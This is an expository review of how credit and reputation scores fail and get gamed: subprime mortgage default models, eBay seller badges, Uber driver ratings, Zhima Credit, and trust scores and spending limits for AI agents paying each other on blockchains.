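The same change in lenders' behavior can make forecasts wrong at every score. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) distinguishes hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information, which a lender can learn but can't prove to anyone else. For example, a loan officer may find out in an interview that an applicant is likely to lose their job, or that an appraiser has exaggerated the value of the house. A lender that keeps the loan has a reason to collect soft information. An investor who buys the loan sees only the hard information and pays the same price either way, so a lender that sells the loan doesn't collect the rest.

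Suppose 100 applicants have identical scores and deposits. Ninety of them have a 5% chance of default, and the other ten, who are about to lose their jobs, have a 50% chance. If the lender interviews everyone and turns away the ten, 5% of its loans default. If it stops interviewing, 9.5% default. The scores haven't changed and summarize the credit file as accurately as before, but the same score now corresponds to a higher default rate because the interviews no longer screen out the riskiest applicants.

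Rajan and colleagues studied securitised subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2006. The borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially at low scores, where interviewing the borrower is most useful. Lenders seem to have stopped using the other information they once had about borrowers.

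Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer loans, and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults from 2001 onwards, and the shortfall grew as securitisation increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small deposits and little paperwork, for whom soft information should matter most. They also fitted a model to only part of the early period and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000. Its errors averaged about zero, so applying a model to later loans doesn't in itself produce the shortfall.

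Falling house prices seem to explain only part of the model's errors. They hurt people with small deposits most, so they could produce much the same pattern, but the model was already predicting too few defaults for loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model every year on recent loans and gave it the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, about half of the error remained. State averages miss a lot of local variation, so house prices may explain somewhat more than half.

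The mistake was large enough that Standard & Poor's, which rated these loans for investors, raised the number of defaults its model predicted for loans without paperwork by about 60% in November 2007. Lucas's warning about old data applied here to the lenders who used the score, since the borrowers may not have changed their behavior.

### Models that failed without private securitisation

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation working paper, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) doubt that securitisation is the main reason the models failed. Private investors bought about 42% of new first mortgages packaged into securities in 2006 and almost none after 2008. If their demand had caused the failure, later models should have worked.

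Kiefer and Mayock used records of millions of mortgages, both ordinary and subprime, made between 2004 and 2016. They counted a loan as defaulted if, within two years, the borrower fell 90 days behind, went bankrupt or entered foreclosure, or the lender wrote off the loan. They fitted a separate model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in every other year. They also gave some models the actual changes in house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates over the next two years, which no lender could have known in advance.

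| Model fitted to loans from | Applied to loans from | Given the later economy? | Error, home purchases | Error, refinancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | No | −37% | −52% |
| 2007 | 2006 | No | +47% | +113% |
| 2006 | 2007 | Yes | −12% | −32% |
| 2005 | 2015 | Yes | +109% | +86% |
| 2009 | 2015 | Yes | +42% | +52% |

A minus sign means the model predicted too few defaults. A difference of one year was enough to cause a large error, and knowing how the economy would turn out reduced that error but did not remove it. The last row counts against Rajan and colleagues' argument, because hardly any private securitisation took place in either year. Kiefer and Mayock also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many simple decision rules, but it usually did worse than the ordinary model.

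In practice, a lender would have done worse than the first row suggests. Defaults take up to two years to appear, so nobody could have fitted this model to 2006 loans until 2008. A lender in 2007 had to rely on loans from 2005 or earlier.

Models did work when conditions stayed similar. The predictions of one fitted to home purchases in 2012 were never off by more than 20% for loans made between 2013 and 2016. Kiefer and Mayock suggest that how borrowers' files relate to default depends on what borrowers expect of the economy and what then happens to it. For example, a small deposit is dangerous mainly when house prices fall. Borrowers who made no deposit in 2007 were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those with large deposits, other things being equal, but for loans made in 2016 the difference was under one point.

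Still, Kiefer and Mayock have shown only that models can fail without private securitisation, which may still have done harm when it was common. Lenders also did not go back to keeping their loans. In 2019 they sold or securitised about 61% of new first mortgages through Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the government agency Ginnie Mae. Kiefer and Mayock think these buyers were harder to fool because lenders dealt repeatedly with the same few well-informed institutions. That is plausible, but it means that their comparison of later years with earlier ones is between two kinds of buyer.

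The two papers also explain different errors. The 2009 model predicted too many defaults in 2015, when the economy was stronger. Rajan and colleagues found that models predicted too few defaults during a boom, most of all where an interview would have helped. The most likely explanation is that changes in the economy make all such models unreliable, and that lenders who stopped asking borrowers questions made them worse in the years before 2007.

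Albanesi and Vamossy's machine-learning model predicted default rates to within about two percentage points in each of the five score bands, which seems to contradict this. But they averaged over ten years, so predictions that were too low before the crisis could cancel out predictions that were too high after it. Their model also covered every kind of debt and included people already in default, most of whom stay in default from one quarter to the next.

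### What a fixed cut-off assumes

The ranking of borrowers usually holds up in a recession because everyone becomes riskier at once. On the scale described earlier, a score of 600 means repayment odds of 50 to 1, and every 20 points double the odds. If a recession cuts the odds to a third at every score, someone with 620 still has twice the odds of someone with 600. But 600 now means odds of about 17 to 1, and the default rate at that score rises from 2% to 5.7%. To admit only people with odds of at least 50 to 1, a lender would have to raise its cut-off from 600 to 632.

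In Kiefer and Mayock's data, the average FICO score of home buyers barely changed before the financial crisis, from 708 for loans made in 2004 to 705 for loans made in 2007. But the share who defaulted within two years rose from 3.5% to 11.8%, an increase that an authority watching only the scores would have missed.

Whether this matters depends on what the cut-off is for. A housing agency that wants to give 1,000 places to the safest applicants needs only the ranking, but one that has promised that no more than 5% of its loans will default needs to know the current default rate at each score. A fixed cut-off such as the Federal Housing Administration's 580 makes sense as a limit on risk only if borrowers who score 580 keep defaulting at about the same rate, and on this evidence that rate can change a great deal within two or three years.

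A cut-off also relies on the ranking where it is weakest, between people close to the line. A change in lenders' habits won't reverse the order of broad groups, because someone with a score of 740 is so much safer than someone with 600. But two people just either side of a cut-off carry nearly the same risk. If one pays to be added to a stranger's credit card, or a lender stops interviewing applicants who score above 620, that can be enough to put them in the wrong order.

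## How have trust scores for AI agents on public blockchains performed?

The public ratings have performed badly. On two of the three blockchains researchers have examined closely, writing a rating costs less than a cent. Few ratings refer to any purchase, and most come from accounts that share a source of money. Scores built from payments are harder to fake, but the main test of them measured whether they predict a buyer's next purchase, not whether they predict good service.

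### How agents pay and rate each other

AI agents can pay each other through the x402 protocol. Suppose a trip-planning agent needs a web page translated, and another agent offers to do it for one cent. The planner requests the translation, and the seller's server replies with the web's standard "payment required" code and its terms. The planner signs a payment authorisation and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. The payment is usually in USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar. Most x402 payments are tiny. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million over 30 days on the blockchain Base, averaging 5.5 cents each.

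The ERC-8004 registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on Base and BNB Smart Chain a few days later. One registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes its services. In another, any account can rate an agent, except those of the agent's registered owner or operator. A rating is a number with two labels, such as "uptime", and can include a file of evidence. The standard also describes a third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had launched it on these three chains by May 2026.

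Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026, covering 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed a service. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file at all, so nothing in the registry showed what they did.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
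|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers who share a source of money with others | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents that keep any rating without those reviewers | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

The registries have grown quickly since then. Jin and colleagues report that Base alone had 418,959 ratings by 3 August, but they did not examine whether the newer ratings were more reliable.

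### Numbers without a common scale

The registry met none of the four conditions that Xiong and colleagues set for a trustworthy score. The first condition was that values be comparable, but the standard is designed to let reviewers record percentages, response times or dollars of revenue in the same field and choose their own labels. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures.

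A buyer can ask for the average under a single label, but this doesn't solve the problem, because people use different scales under the same label. Half of the ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum were between 4 and 86, because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Some people used "reachable" for a yes-or-no answer and others for a mark out of 100.

### How many ratings does it take to reach 90?

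The second condition is that no single rating should swing the average. The registry accepts numbers up to 1 followed by 38 zeros, positive or negative, so one rating can move any agent's average to any level. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

A limit of 100 on each rating would prevent this, but an attacker could still post several perfect ratings. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of top ratings needed to reach a target τ is

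k = n × (τ − m) / (v_max − τ), rounded up

where v_max is the highest rating allowed. The top line is the number of points by which the existing ratings fall short of the target, and each new top rating makes up v_max − τ of them. Take an agent with 20 ratings that average 80. To reach 90 it has to make up 20 × 10 = 200 points, and each rating of 100 supplies 10, so it needs 20 perfect ratings. On Base they would cost about 5 cents in total. Reaching 95 would take 60 ratings and cost about 16 cents.

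Most agents need far fewer perfect ratings because they have few existing ratings to outweigh. Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to agents whose ratings appeared to be out of 100. On each chain, the median agent needed only one perfect rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The median cost of manipulating a score is therefore the cost of one rating, which ranges from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum.

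Using the median rating instead of the average would stop a single extreme rating from deciding the score. But it wouldn't help much, because someone could outvote 20 honest reviewers with 21 fake ones for about 6 cents on Base.

The ERC-8004 specification warns against relying on unfiltered averages, because one party can create many reviewers. Its function for calculating an average requires the caller to list the reviewers to include. The standard leaves it to other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. Without them, a buyer who has never used the market has no basis for choosing reviewers.

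### Ratings without purchases

The third condition is that ratings should reflect real interactions. On every chain, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments by each reviewer on Base. Only 6.2% had sent anyone a payment of the type x402 uses during the study, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

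The missing payments don't prove that the other ratings are fake. A customer may pay from one account and rate from another, and a monitoring service doesn't need to buy anything to check whether an agent's server responds. Labels such as "reachable" suggest that some reviewers were running such checks. Their ratings might be accurate, but they would show only that an agent is running, not that it does good work.

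Asking reviewers to attach a proof doesn't help if nobody checks it. On Base, 770 ratings declared a proof of payment, and 92.6% of them came from reviewers who shared a source of money with others, the same proportion as among ratings with no evidence. Even a valid proof may not identify the seller. Of 669 ratings on Base that included an x402 payment code, 668 pointed to payments into a single escrow account, which passes the money on to sellers in separate transfers.

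The fourth condition is that manipulation should cost more than it can earn. Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one rating. This comparison probably overstates the incentive to fake ratings, because $0.70 is all the money the agent had received, and a better rating would bring in only some extra sales. Nobody has measured how many sales a rating brings in. But a rating costs only a quarter of a cent and the registry imposes no penalty for faking one, so almost any gain would meet the first section's condition for profitable faking.

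### Who wrote the ratings?

A new account on these blockchains needs some of the chain's own currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account, then who first funded that funder, and so on. They treated reviewers whose funding traced back to the same origin as a possible coordinated group. This test flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base.

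The test can flag innocent people. Two strangers have the same first sender if they withdraw their first coins from the same exchange, or if they are customers of the same company that manages wallets for their agents. Xiong and colleagues excluded senders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they don't mention excluding wallets that belong to exchanges. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, used a similar test on payments and excluded exchanges. They also warn that common funding alone never proves that one party controls the accounts.

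The test also misses some coordinated groups. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts, and each account gave ten agents a perfect score of 100. All but one of the accounts then went permanently inactive. Because the money came through a contract, the shared-sender test would not link them.

The reviewers' behavior is stronger evidence than the source of their money. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers who first received funds from the same address wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. Nearly three-quarters of those ratings were exactly 70, and 6,295 of them arrived within 24 hours. These reviewers are unlikely to have been 20 unrelated customers of one exchange. Even if every other reviewer on the chain were independent, most of its ratings would still come from this group.

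The motive is less clear. On Ethereum it looks like promotion. Among agents that listed a service and also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised scores by a median of 9.1 points, so the flagged reviewers had made agents look worse. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated at least 94% of the agents in every category, including agents with no file. Someone trying to win customers for an agent has no obvious reason to rate thousands of empty entries. Xiong and colleagues describe the pattern as automated seeding of reputations.

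The registry's ratings had become unreliable before anyone had shown that good ratings bring much reward, so it is not a simple example of Goodhart's law. If markets adopt the proposals to give agents more authority as their reputations improve, they will add a strong motive to manipulate the ratings, and doing so already costs almost nothing.

If the scores measure something about the agent, an agent that scores well on one chain should tend to score well on another. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05, and among 28 rated on both Ethereum and Base it was 0.14. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, so these samples give no evidence that an agent's score on one chain predicts its score on another. This is only a rough check, because the second sample is small and nearly all the BNB Smart Chain scores in the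 first were between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation to compare.

### Are the payments any more reliable?

Payments are not always better evidence than ratings, because an account can pay itself. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 20% of them, the payer and the recipient were the same account. Three accounts made nearly all of these self-payments, about 27 million, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November 2025.

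Other payments were circular. One operator's 337 accounts made 31.6 million payments into a central account, which sent 98% of the $415,765 it received back to the account that had funded the 337 accounts. In total, 21.2% of payments, making up 54% of the value, were provably fictitious, meaning that no money left the payer's own account or closed group of accounts. Another 63.8% of payments were between accounts in a linked group, but at least a little money left the group.

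These payments are cheap to make because facilitators usually cover the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in fees, or about a quarter of a cent each, which the facilitators would pay. They call the number of payments "a Goodhart metric" because the incentive to transact affects it more than real use of the services does.

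The linked groups may include some genuine trade, because a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents could produce the same pattern. The blockchain wouldn't show the real demand behind those payments. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for independent trade, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure covers payments to sellers listed in the main public catalogue from buyers with no visible link to them. The upper figure covers all payments that could not be proven fictitious. A score that counts payments could mostly measure the activity of a few operators.

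### Starting from sellers the buyer already uses

*Anduin*, a paper from Circle Research, describes a way to score sellers from payments without relying on the payment total. The method starts with the sellers a buyer has already paid, finds those sellers' other customers, and checks who else those customers pay.

Suppose our trip planner has paid a translator $4. A second customer has paid $8 to the translator and $8 to a proofreader, and a third has paid each of them $1. The proofreader's maximum-flow score, described in the section on faked transactions, would be 4, because it cannot exceed the $4 the planner has paid. This limit makes scores hard to inflate, but it also leaves 78% of buyers with sellers tied for first place. The paper's preferred version multiplies the planner's $4 by the number of customers who have paid both sellers. Two customers have done so here, so the limit rises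 to 8 and the proofreader scores 8.

A dishonest proofreader can create fake customers, but they count only if they also pay the translator, and the proofreader can't get that money back. *Anduin* proves that an attacker who spends a given amount with honest sellers can't raise a score above that amount, no matter how many accounts the attacker opens.

The researchers collected records of 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from March to August 2026. They calculated scores from the 90 days up to 21 June, then checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank a new seller first, or in the top 25, on every test buyer's list.

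| Method | Top choice was the next new seller | Cost of first place | Cost of the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Preferred version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The new method's first choice was right 23% of the time, which is impressive given that the average list had 381 sellers. Simply counting shared customers predicts just as well, but the new method is harder to attack. Capturing first place costs $8,259 under the new method and $358 under the customer count. Ranking by raw usage makes first place even more expensive to capture, because a new seller would need 12.8 million fake payments to overtake the market leader. However, raw usage predicts poorly, and a place in its top 25 costs only $310.

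Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day data, only 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days, and the test covers only the 813 of those who paid an established seller for the first time. These 813 may be unusually active, and the test doesn't show how well the scores would work for the other 99.4% of buyers.

### What does a payment say about service?

The method predicts a buyer's next purchase, which may be a bad one. An x402 payment records that an agent paid, not whether it was satisfied with what it got. Repeat purchases would be a better sign of satisfaction, but 51% of the buyer-seller pairs in the data had only one payment. Some of those buyers may have needed the service only once and others may have been disappointed, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

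Linked accounts may also make the predictions look better than they are. If one operator runs hundreds of accounts that all pay the same sellers, it is easy to predict that the next account will do the same. The researchers removed payments from an account to itself, but not payments within linked groups like those Ling and colleagues found. Repeating the test without those groups would show how much of the 23% comes from independent buyers.

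The proof also assumes that the attacker has no real customers, and the preferred version can fail badly without that assumption. Suppose the proofreader is dishonest but has one genuine customer, who has paid $100 to the proofreader and $100 to the translator. The planner's $4 limits the proofreader's score to 4. The proofreader now opens 24 fake accounts, and each pays one cent to the translator and one cent to the proofreader. With 25 shared customers, the formula raises the limit to 25 × $4 = $100, and the score rises to 100, whereas plain maximum flow would have kept it at 4. The attack costs about a dollar at the paper's average network fee of 1.7 cents.

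A second assumption is that all the sellers the buyer already uses are honest. If the attacker also owns the translator, the fake customers' payments to it return to the attacker, who loses only the fees. Someone could therefore sell the planner one good translation for a cent, then use that connection to promote a dishonest service under another name.

Individual buyers are cheap to target. The $8,259 total works out to about $10 for each of the 813 buyers, or 20% of what they had spent. The largest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and an attacker could capture first place on its list for $291, or 2.3% of that spending. If the buyer followed the list, the attacker would recover the cost by diverting just over two days of its spending. The real cost may be lower, because the calculation counts the attacker's payments to honest sellers as a complete loss, even though the attacker receives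 services it might be able to use or resell.

### Limiting how much a cheat can take

AgentValve, a protocol by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money buyers can have at risk with dishonest sellers, instead of trying to identify honest ones. Each agent extends a fixed dollar amount of trust to others. A payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust along a chain of agents from the buyer to the seller, and the protocol reserves that trust until the buyer reports how the purchase went.

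Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to members of a dishonest group, and nobody else trusts the group. Honest buyers can never have more than $20 at risk with the group at once, even if its members open thousands of accounts and praise each other. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under simple policies that based each identity's limit on its ratings or sales, the amount at risk rose 10,000-fold.

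If the buyer is satisfied, the protocol frees the reserved trust and increases the buyer's direct trust in the seller by the price. If the buyer complains, the protocol destroys the reserved trust along the whole chain. If the buyer doesn't report anything before a deadline, the protocol frees the reserved trust without adding more.

The protocol starts with a set of accounts called TrustRoots, which somebody has to choose and which it assumes are honest. A new seller can get trust from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount, so a cheat who pays $20 to enter can at first put only $20 of buyers' money at risk. But a seller who completes $500 of good sales gains $500 of direct trust, and could later take $500 for new orders without delivering. As in *Tempting the Agent*, a better record lets the seller steal more, and only future income or a stake can offset the temptation.

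The protection is expensive for small purchases. Approving a common payment on Ethereum costs about 4 to 21 cents, while the median payment in the *Anduin* data was one cent. The protection might suit a $50 purchase, or a chain with much lower fees. Posting a rating costs less on Base than on Ethereum, and if the cost of approving a payment fell by the same proportion, it would be between 0.2 and 1 cent.

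AgentValve would also block many legitimate payments in a new market. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between them. Thirteen went through under the tightest limits on the length and number of trust chains, and 50 under the loosest. Another 44 would have failed under any limits because there wasn't enough trust between the two parties. In simulated networks with many more connections, nearly all payments succeeded under loose limits, so the problem should shrink if real markets become as well connected.

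Dishonest buyers can also do damage by buying through a chain of honest agents and then complaining falsely, which destroys trust between those agents. The protocol limits this by requiring attackers to first gain trust by paying honest sellers. If chains can have at most six links, an attacker can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents for each dollar paid to honest sellers. An attacker who gets a refund keeps the trust that the payment created, so the attack may cost less than this limit suggests.

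The limit applies to the money at risk at any one moment, not to total losses. If a cheated buyer doesn't report the fraud before the deadline, the protocol frees the trust and the seller can cheat again. With a one-week deadline and $20 of trust, a seller whose victims never complained could take $20 a week, or $1,040 in a year. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice fraud, but it also keeps trust tied up longer after honest purchases. On eBay, most disputes came without a negative rating, and a program that buys thousands of one-cent services may be even less likely than an eBay buyer to check what it received.

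## What happens when access and privileges depend on the score?

When a privilege depends on a score, people do what the score requires and often little more. On eBay, sellers who narrowly missed a badge cut their late deliveries, while sellers well within the limit let theirs gradually rise. Scoring mistakes mostly affect newcomers, people with few transactions and people whose customers are hard to please. Designers of AI agent systems now propose similar rules for software that spends money, but there is no evidence yet that they work.

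### A stricter badge on eBay

Until 2009, eBay gave a "Powerseller" badge to sellers who sold at least 100 items or $1,000 worth of goods a month and kept 98% positive feedback. One of its senior directors told researchers that the badge had encouraged sellers to sell more, and that service sometimes suffered as a result. In September 2009, eBay replaced it with the Top Rated Seller badge, which also required very low rates of complaints and low ratings. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%. Sellers who qualified got 20% off their commission and a higher place in search results.

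Raising the standard for a badge changes what buyers expect from every seller. Suppose a category has equal numbers of sellers who satisfy 90%, 70% and 50% of buyers. If the top two groups have badges, buyers can expect 80% from a badged seller and 50% from an unbadged one. If eBay takes the badge away from the middle group, these averages rise to 90% and 60%, although no seller has changed. The middle group loses because buyers now expect 60% from it instead of 80%.

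*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) tested this reasoning on about 400 product categories. The share of badged sellers who would fail the new rule ranged from under 10% to 50% across categories, and the study compared the categories with higher shares to the rest. Prices moved as the example suggests. Within three months, sellers who kept the badge were getting about 5% more for the same product, those who had never had one were getting nearly 3% more, and those who lost it were getting slightly less.

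Categories where the share of badged sellers who lost their badges was 10 percentage points higher attracted 1.2% more new sellers in the first three months, but this effect had faded after six months. The new sellers were also better, and this difference lasted through the first year. The model predicts more very good and very poor newcomers, and fewer in between. The best fifth of new sellers were clearly better. The estimates for the worst new sellers are consistent with the prediction but too imprecise to confirm it.

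Among established sellers, those who lost the badge and regained it within three months improved most clearly. This is weaker evidence of extra effort than it looks, because only sellers who met the stricter standard could regain the badge. eBay began favouring badged sellers in search results at the same time, so the badge alone may not explain the changes. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues estimate that buyers gained about 2%, using a rough method that compares what winning bidders were willing to pay with what they paid.

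Part of a badge's value comes from its scarcity. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2014) found that a badge on eBay's British site increased demand more in categories where few other sellers had one.

In 2010, eBay added buyer protection, which refunds buyers if a purchase doesn't arrive or isn't as described. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and two colleagues, 2016) estimates that this raised total welfare by 2.9%. Sellers' quality improved, and more bad sellers left. The premium for a badge shrank because buyers with a guarantee have less need for a trusted seller. In the honesty condition, a smaller premium weakens the incentive to protect a good record, but a guarantee that recovers the money from the seller also reduces the gain from cheating, and on these estimates the second effect was larger.

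### Rewarding what sellers control

By 2015, an eBay seller could lose the badge because of low ratings, negative feedback or a buyer's claim that had already been settled. eBay decided this was unfair to sellers whose customers were harsh or whose courier was slow. From February 2016 it counted only cancelled orders, claims the seller had failed to resolve, and deliveries that tracking data showed were late.

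A simulation in *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) shows how the old rule could misclassify small sellers. Suppose the limit is a 2% complaint rate, and 1% of buyers complain even though the seller does everything right. A seller with 2,000 orders will almost certainly pass, but one with 20 orders has an 18% chance of failing, because a single complaint puts it over the limit. If 3% of buyers complain, the large seller almost never passes, while the small one still has a 54% chance of passing because it gets no complaints.

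Hui, Jin and Liu followed 380,978 sellers through the change. They compared sellers whose late delivery rates had been just above the new 5% limit (5% to 6%) with sellers just below it (4% to 5%). After the announcement, the first group's rate fell by 0.46 percentage points relative to the second's, and by another 0.31 points once the rule took effect. Among sellers who had been far below the limit, late delivery rates rose towards it.

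Some of this convergence would have happened anyway, because sellers tend to return to their usual level after an unusually lucky or unlucky year. But luck doesn't explain why the gap narrowed again when the rule took effect, so many sellers were probably aiming for the cutoff.

One worry, discussed in the section on Goodhart's law, is that people neglect whatever a score leaves out. Hui, Jin and Liu found no clear change in complaints about missing or misdescribed items, or in the share of positive feedback. Sellers apparently did not neglect these parts of the service, but buyers did not become noticeably happier. Sifat and Alam (2026) report in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* that buyers gave the badge more weight in categories where eBay's new measures matched customers' own reports more closely.

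The new rule also unexpectedly increased large sellers' share of sales in categories with harsh buyers, relative to other categories. Large sellers had the most to gain from the badge because it still required 100 sales a year and covered a seller's whole business. In an interview with Sifat and Alam, the researchers suggested giving badges to individual listings, so that a small seller could earn one for a single product.

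### Drivers near the cut-off

A seller who loses a badge can keep selling, but a ride-hailing driver with a low rating can lose the work altogether. Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings, from one to five stars, and may deactivate the account if the average falls below a minimum that varies by city. According to internal documents published by Business Insider in 2015, the minimum was 4.6, and 2% to 3% of drivers were below it.

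A cutoff of 4.6 leaves only the top tenth of the scale safe. A driver's average falls to 4.6 if 10% of passengers give one star and the rest give five, or if 40% give four stars and the rest give five. Passengers who give four stars as a good mark are therefore helping to get the driver removed. New drivers are especially at risk because they have few ratings. A single one-star rating among ten lowers an otherwise perfect average to 4.6, while one among 500 barely changes it.

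Small prejudices matter when the range is so narrow. If 5% of passengers give a driver three stars instead of five because of the driver's race, the average falls by 0.1, enough to take a driver from 4.65 to 4.55. Alex Rosenblat, Karen Levy and colleagues warned in 2017 that such ratings could let customers' biases decide who keeps a job, even where the law forbids employers to act on the same biases. They did not have Uber's data, so they could not measure how often this happens. Tristan Botelho and colleagues found direct evidence in 2025 on a platform that matches customers with home repair workers. Customers rated non-white workers lower on a five-star scale, and the gap disappeared when the platform switched to thumbs up or thumbs down. A mildly prejudiced customer may take off one star but will seldom give good work a thumbs down.

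Drivers' rights of appeal depend on where they work. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. In the United States, the rules vary by state and city. Washington State, for example, gives ride-hailing drivers a right to appeal.

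Having a person make the decision protects drivers only if that person can examine what produced the score. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in deactivating several drivers for alleged fraud. Ratings are even harder to review. An employee can confirm that 4.55 is less than 4.6, but can't tell from an unexplained three-star rating whether the driving was bad or the passenger was prejudiced.

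### Zhima Credit

Ant, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay, launched Zhima Credit (also called Sesame Credit) in 2015. It scored users from 350 to 950 based on their payments, purchases, assets, personal details and friends. People with good scores could rent bicycles or cars and book hotels without a deposit. For a time, very high scorers could also apply for some foreign visas with less paperwork and use a fast lane at Beijing's airport.

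Zhima was a private company's service that users could choose to join, though people often confuse it with the Chinese government's social credit system. The government's system consists mainly of blacklists and records of whether people and companies have obeyed laws and court orders. Some cities have tried points schemes, but there is no single national score. The two systems overlapped in one respect, because Ant lowered the Zhima scores of people on the courts' list of those who had disobeyed judgments.

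Waiving a deposit is a fairly safe use for a score. The rental company can lose at most the bicycle, and a customer with a low score can still pay the deposit and ride. The people wrongly refused a waiver were mainly those with little history on Alipay, however reliable they were elsewhere. A fast lane at an airport is harder to justify, since a record of paying bills has no obvious relevance to airport security.

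Users traded tips for raising their scores, such as paying for more things through Alipay and befriending people with high scores. Doing these things would not make someone more likely to return a borrowed bicycle. Ant kept the formula secret, so outsiders could not tell how well the tips worked or how well the score predicted behavior.

In 2015, China's central bank told Ant and seven other companies to prepare for licences to run personal credit bureaus. Wan Cunzhi, an official at the bank, said in 2017 that none of them met the required standard, partly because they had conflicts of interest. A company that sells goods and loans has its own reasons to favour some customers. In 2018, the bank licensed a single new bureau, Baihang, in which all eight companies held minority stakes. The bank therefore objected mainly to who controlled the scores, and was less concerned about gaming.

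### Spending limits for AI agents

Three people have recently published Internet-Drafts with designs that tie an AI agent's authority to its record. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The IETF has not endorsed any of the three designs.

Sharif (2026), in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*, proposes specific limits:

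| Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum wait before moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | $0 | $0 | None |
| 20–39 | $10 | $50 | 7 days |
| 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 14 days |
| 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30 days |
| 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | – |

The score is the average of five marks, for verified code, successful transactions, consistent behavior, time in service and a lack of anomalies. An agent with zero for time in service and full marks for everything else scores 80. Each successful payment adds another half point, up to 30 points, regardless of its value. The main obstacle for a cheat is therefore the waiting time, which adds up to 51 days.

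Sharif concedes that a patient attacker could reach the top level in 60 days or more, but suggests that running a legitimate business for that long might cost more than the fraud would bring in. This seems optimistic because a one-cent payment counts as much as a large one and the top level allows $200,000 a day. Payments between agents of the same developer earn no points, but someone with two developer accounts under different names could get around that. The system also flags any payment more than five times an agent's usual size, but an agent whose payments have averaged $1,000 could make 40 payments of $5,000 in one day without triggering this check.

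The system can also penalize honest agents. If an agent with a $100 limit makes three $90 purchases within an hour, the system treats it as probing for weaknesses, blocks it and deducts 15 points. Idle agents lose points too. An agent with a score of 45 falls to 15 after 90 days without activity, which cuts its spending limit to zero. It regains the points when it becomes active again, but it may have no way to become active if it can't spend.

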